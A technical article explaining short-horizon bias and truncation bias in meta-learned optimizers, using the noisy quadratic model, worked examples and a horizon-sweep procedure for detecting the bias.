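# Short-horizon bias and truncation in meta-learned optimizers

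## Learned optimizers and why their training is cut short

In machine learning, an optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to the model. People designed nearly all the optimizers in use, and Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, describe hand-designed rules such as Adam and Muon as still the dominant choice in practice. A learned optimizer is instead produced by training. Its designers run it on many small training problems, measure how well it does, and adjust it until it does better.

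A serious training run takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps, and hardly anyone has the compute to tune an optimizer over thousands of such runs. Designers therefore train the optimizer on much shorter runs, or on pieces of long ones, and hope that the result carries over. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found that it did not carry over in their experiments. Tuning over a short stretch favoured learning rates that were far too small, which brought quick gains but left the model worse off in the end. They named this effect short-horizon bias.

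### From a training step to a learned optimizer

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. A loss measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples, and the gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

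$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla \ell_t(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the set of all weights after $t$ steps, $\ell_t$ is the loss on the batch drawn at step $t$, and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 whose gradient is 2 moves to 0.48. Because each batch is a random sample, its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the full data set.

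A learning-rate schedule fixes $\alpha_t$ for every step. One common schedule raises the rate over the first few percent of the run and then lowers it along a cosine curve to zero, so the user has to decide the run's length in advance. More elaborate optimizers add memory. Momentum keeps a decaying trace of past gradients, and Adam also scales each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradients. Even these optimizers have only a few settings for the user to choose.

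A learned optimizer, as Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers*, define it, replaces that handful with a flexible function whose many parameters are themselves the object of training. The function is usually a small neural network. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, give a full account of the one that Metz and colleagues built. For each weight it takes in 39 numbers. They include the gradient, the weight's present value, running averages of the gradient over three time scales, averages of the squared gradient, and a group of numbers that encode how many steps have gone by. Two hidden layers of four units each turn these into a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, and the weight moves by

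$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are constants, both set to 0.001 to keep training stable. The whole network has 197 parameters. The same copy serves every weight in the model, so an optimizer trained on tiny models can at least run on a large one.

A learned optimizer that receives the step count as an input can learn its own learning-rate schedule. An update rule that doesn't receive the step count can also contain a schedule. Wu and colleagues cite Adagrad, a hand-designed optimizer that divides by a sum of squared gradients rather than an average. The sum only grows, so the steps shrink. Learned optimizers can therefore have the same problems as learned schedules, and much of the evidence on short-horizon bias comes from schedules, where the bias is easier to see.

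### Two nested levels

Training a learned optimizer takes two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop is ordinary training of some model on some data, the inner problem. The outer loop, meta-training, adjusts the optimizer. With $\theta$ for the optimizer's parameters, $z_t$ for its inputs at step $t$ and $U$ for the update it computes, the two levels are

$$\text{inner:} \quad w_{t+1} = w_t - U(z_t;\theta), \qquad t = 0,\dots,T-1$$

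$$\text{outer:} \quad \min_\theta\; L_T(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(w_t)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is an inner problem drawn from a collection, including its starting weights, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over that collection. The meta-objective $L_T$ has horizon $T$, the number of inner steps it covers. Although $\theta$ does not appear in the sum, every $w_t$ depends on it, because different optimizer parameters would have produced different weights.

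Instead of averaging the loss over the run, the designer could use only the final loss, $\ell_T(w_T)$, which is often closer to what a user wants. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) gives the general form, a sum in which each step's loss has its own weight, and then sets all the weights to one. If all the weight were on the last step, the earlier parts of the run would supply no gradient from which the optimizer could learn.

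Evaluating the meta-objective requires running the inner training steps, and a sequence of these steps is called an unroll. The meta-gradient is the derivative of the meta-objective with respect to $\theta$. Backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule backwards through every step of the unroll. Evolution strategies (ES) estimate it without a backward pass, by running slightly perturbed copies of $\theta$ and comparing their losses. A meta-update then moves $\theta$ against the meta-gradient. Many designers divide the unroll into segments and make a meta-update after each one. The number of steps in a segment is the truncation length, $K$.

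Papers use "unroll" inconsistently, which can mislead readers who compare them. Andrychowicz and colleagues report unrolling an optimizer for 20 steps, meaning a segment of a 100-step run, whereas Moudgil and colleagues use "unroll length" for the whole run, which lasts up to 2,000 steps.

### What full runs would cost

Suppose that meta-training needs 10,000 meta-updates, and that the runs on which people will use the optimizer take 100,000 steps. If every meta-update requires one complete run, meta-training takes

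$$10{,}000 \times 100{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

inner steps. If every meta-update requires only a segment of 50 steps, it takes $10{,}000 \times 50 = 500{,}000$, a two-thousandth as many. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, kept their training problems below a tenth of a second per step. At that limit a single machine would need more than three years for the billion steps and about fourteen hours for the half million. Backward passes, or the perturbed copies that ES requires, raise both figures in about the same proportion.

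Memory is a second obstacle when using backpropagation, which normally needs the weights from every step of the run. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) considered a model with about one gigabyte of weights, trained for tens of thousands of updates. Storing its history would take tens of terabytes. Using complete runs is also slow, because the designer can change the optimizer only once per run.

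In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained each inner model to completion for every estimate of the meta-gradient, partly because this made it straightforward to target the final loss. Meta-training used between one and four thousand of Google's TPU chips for about four weeks, roughly 4,000 TPU-months in all. They call full-length unrolls significantly less compute-efficient than truncated ones, and most researchers don't have access to that much compute.

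### A shorter objective or a truncated gradient

A designer can get from a billion steps to half a million in two ways, which are easy to confuse. The first is to shorten the objective itself, replacing $L_T$ with $L_K$, where $K$ is far below $T$. Every inner run then starts from fresh weights, stops after $K$ steps and counts as finished, so nothing that would have happened after step $K$ influences $\theta$. The meta-gradient may be exact, but it is the gradient of $L_K$ rather than of $L_T$, which is what the user of a long run cares about.

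Alternatively the designer keeps $L_T$ and truncates the gradient. The inner run goes on to step $T$, but after every $K$ steps the designer computes a meta-gradient from the losses in that segment alone, updates $\theta$, and carries the model's weights over into the next segment. What this omits is clearest when the optimizer has a single parameter, a constant learning rate $\alpha$. Let $u_t$ be the derivative of the current weights $w_t$ with respect to $\alpha$. For plain SGD the chain rule, in the form that Wu and colleagues use, gives

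$$\frac{d\ell_t}{d\alpha} = g_t \cdot u_t, \qquad u_{t+1} = u_t - g_t - \alpha H_t u_t, \qquad u_0 = 0$$

where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, its curvature. The vector $u_t$ accumulates the effect that every earlier use of $\alpha$ has had on the present weights. Truncation sets it back to zero at the start of each segment, as if the weights found there owed nothing to $\alpha$. With segments of 50 steps, the loss at step 5,050 bears on $\alpha$ only through the 50 updates since step 5,000, and the influence of the 5,000 updates before that drops out. The resulting error in the meta-gradient is truncation bias.

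The two shortcuts take the same amount of compute per meta-update. Their errors are also similar, because both ignore how an update affects losses much later, and this is presumably why their names get mixed up. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, introduce the problem as "Truncation, or short horizon, bias". Metz and colleagues (2020) use "truncation bias" for a change in the loss surface itself, which is what a shortened objective causes. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) are more careful in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*. They liken their results to those of Wu's group but note that they use many truncations, whereas Wu's group used a single shortened unroll.

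Truncated gradients and shortened objectives need different remedies. A truncated gradient is a faulty estimate of the right quantity, so a better estimator, such as persistent evolution strategies (PES), which Vicol and colleagues introduced, can fix it without longer segments. No estimator can fix a shortened objective. So that they could attribute any failure to the objective, Wu and colleagues computed exact meta-gradients over the short horizon and ran meta-training until it had optimized its objective well, which took more computation than they recommend to practitioners. In some early trials, they had noticed careless meta-training getting stuck at settings that happened to work. They warn against relying on this, because anyone who then improved the meta-training would get a worse optimizer.

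An optimizer trained on 50-step runs is never applied to a half-trained model, whereas one trained on segments of a long run reaches every stage of training, though it reaches the late stages rarely. In the example above, 10,000 segments of 50 steps make up just five complete runs, and $\theta$ changes 2,000 times during each. The weights at step 90,000 therefore result largely from updates made by earlier versions of the optimizer. Vicol and colleagues call this dependence on the past hysteresis, and small meta-updates limit it.

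### From stochastic meta-descent to the recipes of 2026

The idea of running gradient descent on the learning rate predates the current deep learning boom. In 1999, Schraudolph and Giannakopoulos's *Online Independent Component Analysis With Local Learning Rate Adaptation* applied a new technique, stochastic meta-descent, to the separation of mixed signals. It adapts a learning rate for each parameter during a single training run, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. According to Wu and colleagues, the method's approximations biased the meta-gradients, as did accumulating derivatives while the rates were changing. In 2015, Maclaurin and colleagues instead differentiated exactly through entire training runs. To avoid storing the history, they ran SGD with momentum backwards from the final weights, keeping only the few bits that rounding would otherwise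 destroy, which cut the memory needed by a factor of 200 at a momentum of 0.9. Their runs were very short, however. For a small four-layer network, they fitted 800 learning rates, one for each combination of 100 steps, four layers and two types of parameter, typically in 50 meta-updates. In the resulting schedule, every layer took smaller steps in the last ten iterations, a slowdown timed to the end of a 100-step run.

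In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues moved from learning schedules to learning whole update rules. Their optimizer was a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, applied separately to each weight. Training runs again lasted 100 steps, now in segments of 20, and the trained optimizer still beat the hand-designed optimizers it was compared with on a small digit classifier when run to step 200. Segments then grew longer, and Metz and colleagues started with segments of 50 steps in 2019 and 240 to 360 steps in 2020. By 2026 segments were short again. Moudgil and colleagues draw run lengths between 100 and 2,000 steps on a logarithmic scale, so about half the runs are shorter than 450 steps, and they update the optimizer every 50 steps, for 100,000 updates in total. Huang and colleagues also use 50-step segments. Both groups can use such short segments because they estimate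 the meta-gradient with PES, which removes the truncation bias. The 2,000-step limit still shortens the objective, and Moudgil and colleagues went on to use their optimizer for a run of 50,000 steps.

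## Why a short horizon favours small learning rates

Shortening the horizon from 50,000 steps to 2,000 does harm because the two horizons suit different learning rates. To explain the difference, Wu and colleagues used the noisy quadratic, a model of training simple enough to solve on paper. The model comes from *No More Pesky Learning Rates* (2012), in which Schaul, Zhang and LeCun wanted to spare users from tuning the learning rate. They derived a formula for the rate that lowers the expected loss most after the next update, and applied it at every step. Meta-training with a horizon of one step would aim for this same greedy schedule, so comparing it with a schedule fitted to a whole run shows how much a short horizon worsens training.

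### A bowl with a moving minimum

Close to a minimum, almost any smooth loss is roughly a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others. In the noisy quadratic model it is exactly a bowl, everywhere. If the axes follow the bowl's principal directions, the loss on a single batch is a sum with one term per direction:

$$\hat{\ell}(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\,(w_i - c_i)^2$$

The curvature $h_i$ is large in steep directions and small in shallow ones. The minimum on the current batch is at $c_i$, which varies randomly between batches around the true minimum at zero, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. Each batch has the true curvature but a shifted minimum, which models the randomness of real batches.

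In any one direction, a step of SGD with learning rate $\alpha$ gives

$$w' = w - \alpha h (w - c) = (1-\alpha h)\,w + \alpha h\, c$$

The factor $1-\alpha h$ shrinks the distance to the minimum, and $\alpha h c$ adds a random kick. Squaring both sides and averaging over batches removes the cross term, because $c$ averages zero and doesn't depend on $w$. Writing $A$ for the expected squared distance from the minimum, one gets

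$$A' = (1-\alpha h)^2 A + (\alpha h \sigma)^2$$

The excess loss, which is the expected loss minus its lowest possible value, equals $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i A_i$. For plain SGD this recursion is the entire model, so it gives the excess loss at every step of a given schedule without any training. With momentum, Wu and colleagues track five numbers per direction instead of one, because the momentum term has its own mean and variance and is correlated with the weight.

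At a constant learning rate $A$ does not fall to zero. It settles where the shrinking and the kicks balance:

$$A_\infty = \frac{\alpha h \sigma^2}{2 - \alpha h}$$

For small rates, this noise floor is proportional to $\alpha$. How quickly a direction reaches its floor depends on the product $\alpha h$. When $\alpha h$ is 0.5, the shrinking factor removes three quarters of $A$ at every step, and the direction settles almost at once. When $\alpha h$ is 0.001, the factor takes about 350 steps to halve $A$.

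### The greedy learning rate

After one more step, the excess loss will be

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\left[(1-\alpha h_i)^2 A_i + \alpha^2 h_i^2\sigma_i^2\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives the greedy rate:

$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2 A_i}{\sum_i h_i^3\,(A_i + \sigma_i^2)}$$

Schaul and colleagues derived this formula with the squared distance of the current weights in place of $A_i$. Wu and colleagues use its expected value, so the schedule can be computed before the run starts. They also extend the formula to choose the momentum.

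With a single direction the formula reduces to

$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{1}{h}\cdot\frac{A}{A+\sigma^2}$$

Without noise the rate is $1/h$, which takes the weight to the minimum in one step. Noise multiplies this by a fraction that is close to one far from the minimum and falls towards zero near it. Putting the greedy rate back into the recursion gives

$$\frac{1}{A'} = \frac{1}{A} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}$$

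so $1/A$ grows by the same amount at every step, just as the precision of an average grows with each new measurement. The resemblance is exact in the simplest case. If $h$, $\sigma^2$ and the starting value of $A$ are all 1, the greedy rates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the weight at any time is the plain average of its starting value and every batch minimum so far.

All directions share one learning rate, but the formula gives steep directions far more weight because it squares the curvature in the numerator and cubes it in the denominator. Compared with an equally distant direction of curvature 1, a direction of curvature 0.01 has a ten-thousandth of the weight in the numerator and a millionth in the denominator. The greedy rate is therefore close to what it would be if only the steep, noisy directions existed.

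### A steep direction and a shallow one

Two directions are enough to produce the bias. Let the steep one have curvature 1, noise variance 1 and a starting distance of 1 from the minimum. The shallow one has curvature 0.01, no noise and a starting distance of 10. Each contributes 0.5 to the excess loss at the start. One run uses the greedy rate throughout. The other holds the learning rate at 1 for 900 steps and then lowers it over the last 100, to 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/101. The recursion gives these excess losses:

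| Step | Greedy | Hold, then decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.457 | 0.567 |
| 900 | 0.352 | 0.500 |
| 901 | 0.352 | 0.250 |
| 1,000 | 0.343 | 0.005 |

The greedy run has the lower loss for 900 steps in a row. The other run moves ahead after a single step of decay, and by the end its excess loss is about a seventieth of the greedy run's.

While the learning rate stays at 1, every step replaces the weight in the steep direction with the latest batch minimum. The weight's expected squared distance from the true minimum therefore stays at 1, and the excess loss in that direction stays at 0.5 for all 900 steps. The distance in the shallow direction shrinks by one percent per step, from 10 to about 0.001. By step 900, almost all of the remaining loss comes from noise in the steep direction, which the learning rate decay then removes by averaging.

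The greedy learning rates start at 0.505, 0.340 and 0.257, fall to about 0.02 by step 100 and end near 0.014. They cut the steep direction's share of the loss from 0.5 to 0.05 in ten steps, but the distance in the shallow direction falls only from 10 to about 8.2 over the whole run. Each step multiplies that distance by $1-0.01\alpha$, so the total reduction depends almost entirely on the sum of the learning rates, which is about 19 for the greedy run and 904 for the other. The greedy run would need roughly 250,000 steps to reach an excess loss of 0.005.

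The first step shows why the greedy choice is a low rate. Using a rate of 0.505 instead of 1 lowers the loss in the steep direction by 0.25 and raises it in the shallow direction by 0.005. After one step, the reduction is about fifty times the increase, and similar comparisons favour a low rate at every later step. But a few steps at a low rate can remove the noise at any point in the run, while covering the distance in the shallow direction takes hundreds of steps at a high rate. A run that has spent those steps at a low rate can't make them up at the end.

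Comparing constant rates can mislead in the same way. For a run of 1,000 steps without decay, the best constant rate in this example is about 0.175, which gives a final excess loss of 0.063, far better than the greedy schedule. After 900 steps, the run at 0.175 has an excess loss of 0.069, against 0.500 for the run at a rate of 1. If both then spend 100 steps following the greedy rule for the steep direction alone, the run at 0.175 finishes at 0.025 and the run at 1 finishes at 0.005. Wu and colleagues plot this reversal for a larger problem. Small rates gave lower loss after a given number of steps at a constant rate, but larger rates gave lower loss when 50 steps of exponential decay followed, and the two sets of curves were largely unrelated.

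### When the greedy schedule is optimal

Wu and colleagues proved that with a single direction and no momentum, the greedy schedule achieves the lowest possible final loss whatever the horizon. Grosse (2022) explains why in the lecture *Bilevel Optimization and Generalization*. A single number, $A$, describes the state of the run, and a smaller $A$ now can only help later, so minimizing $A$ one step ahead is also the right long-term plan.

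The proof also holds for any number of directions if they all have the same curvature and noise, which Wu and colleagues call the spherical case. The sum of the squared distances then follows the one-direction recursion, so a single number still describes the run. The two-direction example needs two numbers, and the learning rate that is best for one is bad for the other.

A separate learning rate for each direction would also remove the conflict. Schaul and colleagues tried something close to this by giving every weight of a network its own greedy rate. In six tests on digits and small images, each lasting six passes through the data, this version matched or beat SGD with the best of 68 settings on four. A version with a single greedy rate for the whole network did worse on most of the tests. With one hidden layer on digits, its test error was 4.14 percent, against 2.42 for separate rates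 and 2.34 for tuned SGD. This fits the theorem, but the single-rate version also used a cautious approximation that puts its rate below the true greedy value, so the shared rate may not be the only cause. A learned optimizer also computes a separate update for each weight. Per-weight updates remove the conflict only to the extent that the bowl's axes line up with individual weights, and in a neural network they generally don't.

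The other case in which greedy choices do no harm is training without noise. Wu and colleagues rely on a 2015 result by Martens and Grosse, which shows that choosing both the learning rate and the momentum greedily at each step on a noiseless quadratic loss gives the same updates as conjugate gradient. This classical method reaches the lowest loss any gradient-based method can at every step, so a schedule chosen over a longer horizon cannot improve on it.

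That result requires choosing the momentum as well as the learning rate, which is easy to miss in the summary that greedy schedules are optimal when the problem is "either deterministic or spherical". Plain SGD on the two directions above, without the noise, shows why momentum matters. A rate of 1 solves the steep direction exactly, and a rate of 100 then solves the shallow one, so two steps bring the loss to zero. The greedy rates are about 1.01 and 50.5, and they leave a loss of 0.24. Ill-conditioning, meaning a wide spread of curvatures, is therefore enough on its own to make greedy SGD suboptimal, though the harm is much smaller than with noise. The noiseless greedy run halves its loss at every step and is below 0.001 after ten, when the noisy one is still at 0.525. Without noise, the greedy choice also doesn't favour small rates, since every second rate is around 50.

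For an optimizer with momentum, the bias arises only when training is both noisy and ill-conditioned, as ordinary neural-network training is. The theorems also suggest two possible remedies: preconditioning to even out the curvatures and larger batches to reduce the noise.

### A thousand directions

A problem with two directions could be a special case, so Wu and colleagues also ran the recursion for a quadratic with 1,000 directions. They took its curvatures from a distribution on which conjugate gradient converges as slowly as possible, and set the noise so that the variance of the gradient in each direction equals the curvature there. Over a horizon of 250 steps, they compared the greedy schedule with the best constant learning rate and momentum, and with a full schedule fitted by gradient descent on the expected loss at the final step.

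| Schedule | Expected loss at step 250 |
|---|---|
| Optimized for step 250 | 4.25 |
| Best constant rate and momentum | 42.19 |
| Greedy | 63.86 |

The greedy schedule ends with 15 times the loss of the optimized one. Its final loss is also 1.5 times that of a fixed learning rate, even though it can change the rate 250 times and is chosen with full knowledge of the curvatures and the noise.

Wu and colleagues added up the losses separately over the 50 steepest and the 50 shallowest directions. Under the optimized schedule, the loss at first fell a great deal in the shallow directions but hardly at all in the steep ones. After 50 steps the schedule began to lower the learning rate, and the loss in the steep directions dropped sharply. The greedy schedule lowered both learning rate and momentum very early, which helped immediately in the steep directions but left too little movement in the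 shallow ones. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment without noise, the greedy and optimized schedules coincided and were nearly constant.

Gradient descent finds only a locally optimal schedule, so 4.25 is an upper limit on what the best schedule would reach, and the true gap may be wider. The experiment also needed a cap on the learning rate to keep the loss in every direction from rising above its starting value. Without the cap, the fitted schedule let the loss grow enormously mid-run before bringing it down again, which works on an exact quadratic but would ruin the training of a real network.

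### What the model assumes

Real losses are not quadratic, and the cap does not correct for everything the model leaves out. The model assumes that the noise in each direction is independent of the others and that the noise has the same axes as the curvature. Wu and colleagues call this assumption nontrivial, but defend it on the grounds that, under certain conditions, the covariance of the gradients is proportional to a matrix that closely approximates the curvature. The model also assumes that the noise is equally strong wherever the weights are.

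Constant curvature is probably the least realistic assumption. According to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026), the largest curvature in language-model training falls while the learning rate warms up, stays at the edge of stability while the rate is constant, and rises again when the rate decays. In the noisy quadratic, $h$ sets a fixed limit of $2/h$ on the learning rate, but in a real network the learning rate also influences $h$. An early decay may therefore do more harm than the model implies, because the network can move into regions of higher curvature where a high rate would no longer be stable.

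The recursion is still useful at scale. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) applies it to the test losses of large models. In its model, the curvature, noise and starting error in each direction fall off as powers of the direction's rank, which leaves at most seven constants to fit. The formula for an arbitrary schedule is the recursion written out in full, with every later step shrinking both the initial error and the noise from earlier steps.

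The same analysis applies to Adam, which Wu and colleagues treat as SGD in rescaled coordinates. Parts of an optimizer other than a growing sum like Adagrad's can also act as a learning rate schedule. Grosse points to the scale of the preconditioner and to the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator, since raising that constant shrinks the steps. Wu and colleagues also found the same premature decay in small image classifiers.

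### Late decay in language-model training

The best schedule in the two-direction example resembles warmup-stable-decay (WSD), which has since become common in language-model training. WSD raises the learning rate briefly, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it quickly at the end. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) seeks to explain why the loss is higher than under a cosine schedule during the constant phase, then drops steeply during the decay, often to a lower final value. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), the loss under WSD also improves much faster as soon as the decay begins, whereas under a cosine schedule the improvement slows towards the end.

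Wen and colleagues picture the loss as a river valley, with steep hillsides and a river that descends gently along the bottom. *Through the River* (2025) notes similar descriptions of the loss as an ill-conditioned valley, a basin or a ravine. Wen and colleagues proved that, for SGD near a straight river, the expected loss splits into two parts. The river part depends on how far the weights have travelled downstream, which is proportional to the sum of the learning rates. The hill part comes from bouncing between the hillsides and is proportional to the current learning rate. This is essentially the noisy quadratic, except that the river keeps descending, whereas a shallow direction in the quadratic levels out at a minimum.

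For the final phase, they used the recursion for a single noisy direction to derive the decay schedule that brings the hill part down fastest. The result is the greedy rule, with the learning rate falling roughly as one over the number of steps since the decay began. The greedy schedule is thus a good way to end a run, but short-horizon meta-training goes wrong by starting it at the beginning.

Their evidence that real losses have this shape comes partly from a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They measured the loss along the straight line between two checkpoints taken 5 billion tokens apart in a phase of constant learning rate. It dipped in the middle, as it would between opposite hillsides. Between a checkpoint at the start of a decay phase and one at its end, the loss fell smoothly. They also trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters with a variant of WSD that decays at 50,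 100 and 200 billion tokens and returns to the high rate after each of the first two decays. At all three points, the loss was within 0.006 of that from a separate cosine run of the same length, which suggests that briefly returning to a high rate does little or no lasting damage.

Wen and colleagues also suggest that the steep directions come from words that are hard to predict from what precedes them, such as a name after "I am". In a toy language of cities and their residents' names, they showed that the curvature associated with a city equals the unpredictability of its names. Unpredictable data also produce noisy gradients, so the steep directions are the noisy ones, as Wu and colleagues assumed in their 1,000-direction problem.

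Momentum, which Wu's group tuned together with the learning rate, seems to help indirectly in such a valley. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) attributes most of its benefit to the larger learning rate it allows, and little to faster movement along the river at a given rate. Warmup involves a similar trade-off at the start of training. In the quadratic model of *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), a longer warmup slows early progress but lowers later error, so the best warmup depends on the horizon.

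However, the success of late decay doesn't prove the valley picture, because the same loss curves could have another cause. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) compares the loss curves of a 210-million-parameter language model with a worst-case bound for non-smooth convex problems. The bound closely matches the curves for both WSD and cosine schedules, including the sudden drop, without requiring separate steep and shallow directions. The checkpoint measurements are better evidence for the valley because they are taken on the loss surface itself.

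Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, find that a long phase at a high rate is best only for sufficiently hard tasks. They derive the schedule with the lowest final loss for a family of regression problems in which the curvature of the $j$-th direction falls as $j^{-q}$. A second exponent, $s$, measures how quickly the noiseless part of the error falls as the sum of the learning rates grows, and is smaller for harder tasks. The best schedule stays at the highest stable rate for most of the run and decays late if $s$ is below $1-1/q$, but decays from the first step if $s$ is above that threshold. In the second case, the best starting rate also falls as the run gets longer. With $s=2$ and $q=2$, making the run ten times as long cuts the best starting rate to about a quarter of its value.

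Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in a neural network trained on one set of images with two different labellings. Sorting the images into 100 classes worked best when the learning rate decayed over the last 40 percent of the run, while separating animals from everything else worked best when the decay began right after warmup. The runs were short, with five passes through the data and three repetitions each, but they show that early decay alone does not indicate short-horizon bias. Diagnosing the bias requires comparing the schedule with the one a longer horizon would have produced on the same problem.

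Li and colleagues also considered schedules in which the learning rate depends on the number of steps taken so far and never increases. They proved that if the user may rescale the whole schedule for each run but not stretch it, no such schedule attains the best possible rate of improvement as runs get longer. On a hard task with $s=0.5$ and $q=4$, making the run 1,000 times longer can reduce the excess loss by a factor of about 32 if the schedule stretches with the run, but only by about 10 if it doesn't. Schedules tuned for long runs can also do poorly at shorter horizons. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) took cosine schedules tuned for long language-model runs and found that the loss partway through was well above that of runs whose schedules were tuned to end there.

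A learned optimizer that receives the step count but not the planned length of the run has a similar problem. The theorem does not strictly apply to it, because it can respond to gradients and a fixed schedule can't. But the best time to start the decay depends on when the user intends to stop, and the gradients carry no information about that.

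## Testing for the bias in real networks

A designer can detect short-horizon bias by fitting the same schedule at several horizons and checking whether the results agree. Wu and colleagues did this on a real network, and their method also applies to other schedules and to learned optimizers.

### The horizon sweep

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a schedule with a few adjustable numbers and fit it at several widely spaced horizons, the longest as close as possible to the length of the real run. Keep the network and the data the same.
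2. At each horizon, continue meta-training until the meta-objective stops improving, and repeat from very different starting values.
3. Use every fitted schedule for a full-length run, recording the loss throughout.
4. Run the same network at the best constant learning rate that hand-tuning can find.

The schedule should include a constant learning rate as a special case. If a fitted schedule then performs worse than a hand-tuned constant rate, inflexibility can't be the reason, because meta-training could have chosen that constant.

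| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All horizons give similar schedules and final losses | The shortest horizon is long enough for this problem |
| Shorter horizons give lower rates or faster decay, lead early and finish worse | Short-horizon bias |
| Different starting values give different schedules at the same horizon | Meta-training has not converged, so differences between horizons have no clear cause |
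| Even the schedule fitted at full length loses to the constant rate | A fault in the meta-gradient or in meta-training, since the horizon is right |
| Fitted rates are so high that training becomes unstable | A different error, such as missing noise in the simulated steps |

A designer who lacks the compute to meta-train at full length can still carry out the other steps. One full-length run per fitted schedule takes little compute compared with meta-training.

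### Four horizons on a digit classifier

For their sweep, Wu and colleagues used a network with two layers of 100 units and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The schedule was

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{(1 + t/5000)^{\beta}}$$

where meta-training chose the initial rate $\alpha_0$ and the decay exponent $\beta$. An exponent of zero gives a constant rate. The horizons were 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps, and every run started from a network that had already trained for 50 steps, because training behaves differently at the very beginning.

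Meta-training made 5,000 updates, each using a meta-gradient from a complete run over the horizon. As a check, Wu and colleagues also mapped the meta-objective using 2,500 random settings. Meta-training from several random starts appeared to reach the lowest point on the map, and it had difficulty only at the 20,000-step horizon. Wu and colleagues took the best schedule for each horizon from the maps.

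Shorter horizons led to faster decay, and the decay exponents for horizons of 100 and 20,000 steps differed by a factor of more than 100. Schedules from short horizons gave lower losses at first, but those from longer horizons overtook them. After 20,000 steps, the training loss under the schedule from the 100-step horizon was more than 1,000 times the loss under the schedule from the 20,000-step horizon.

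Both ratios make the effect look larger than it is. The formula exaggerates differences in the exponent, because $1 + t/5000$ reaches only 1.02 within 100 steps. Halving the learning rate in that time takes an exponent of 35, which would then cut the rate to a thousandth of its initial value by about step 1,100. With an exponent of 0.35, the rate would still be at 57 percent after 20,000 steps. A network can also bring its training loss on MNIST very close to zero, so a large ratio of losses may correspond to few extra mistakes. Wu and colleagues report smaller differences in classification error. Even so, the 100-step schedule left the network severely undertrained, and the 1,000-step schedule, with a horizon of a twentieth of the run, gave noticeably worse test error than the two longer ones.

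### Adapting the rate during training

Some methods adjust the learning rate while the network trains, so they can respond to each stage of the run. Wu and colleagues tested whether this avoids the bias, using the digit classifier and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After every ten training steps, they paused and made 100 meta-updates to the learning rate and momentum, each based on a simulation of the next five steps. A run of 25,000 training steps therefore required 1.25 million simulated steps, fifty times the number of training steps.

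From widely different starting values, the learning rate quickly fell to a very small value and progress became slow. A hand-tuned constant rate did far better. After 25,000 steps, Wu and colleagues stopped adapting the rate and trained for another 25,000 steps while decaying it exponentially to 0.0001, so that the comparison also included losses after a decay. The runs all behaved alike, which suggests that meta-training had successfully optimized the five-step objective and that the objective itself caused the poor results.

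In the noisy quadratic model, the bias disappears without noise. Wu and colleagues tried to cure the bias by removing the noise from the simulated steps, using a single mini-batch for all five. The learning rates became very large and training was unstable. When every step repeats the same batch, there is no random variation between steps to make a high rate harmful, and the objective favors fitting that batch even where this harms performance on the rest of the data. Since the other settings were unchanged, the noise in the lookahead must have been keeping the rates low. This supports the explanation from the quadratic model, but it also means that designers can't fix the bias simply by leaving the noise out.

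### Short segments of a long run

In 2019, Metz and colleagues found a similar drift towards small rates when the objective covered the whole run and they truncated only the gradient. They trained a small two-layer network on MNIST for 10,000 steps with Adam and tuned Adam's learning rate by meta-training. The rate started at 0.001, already close to the best value. They varied the truncation length but kept the total number of inner steps the same.

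Meta-training lowered the learning rate and increased the loss when segments were short, but raised the rate and reduced the loss when they were 1,000 or 10,000 steps long. Metz and colleagues plotted the meta-gradient for each segment and found that it pointed strongly towards a higher rate in the first segments and slightly towards a lower one in later segments, as the trade-off in the quadratic model would suggest.

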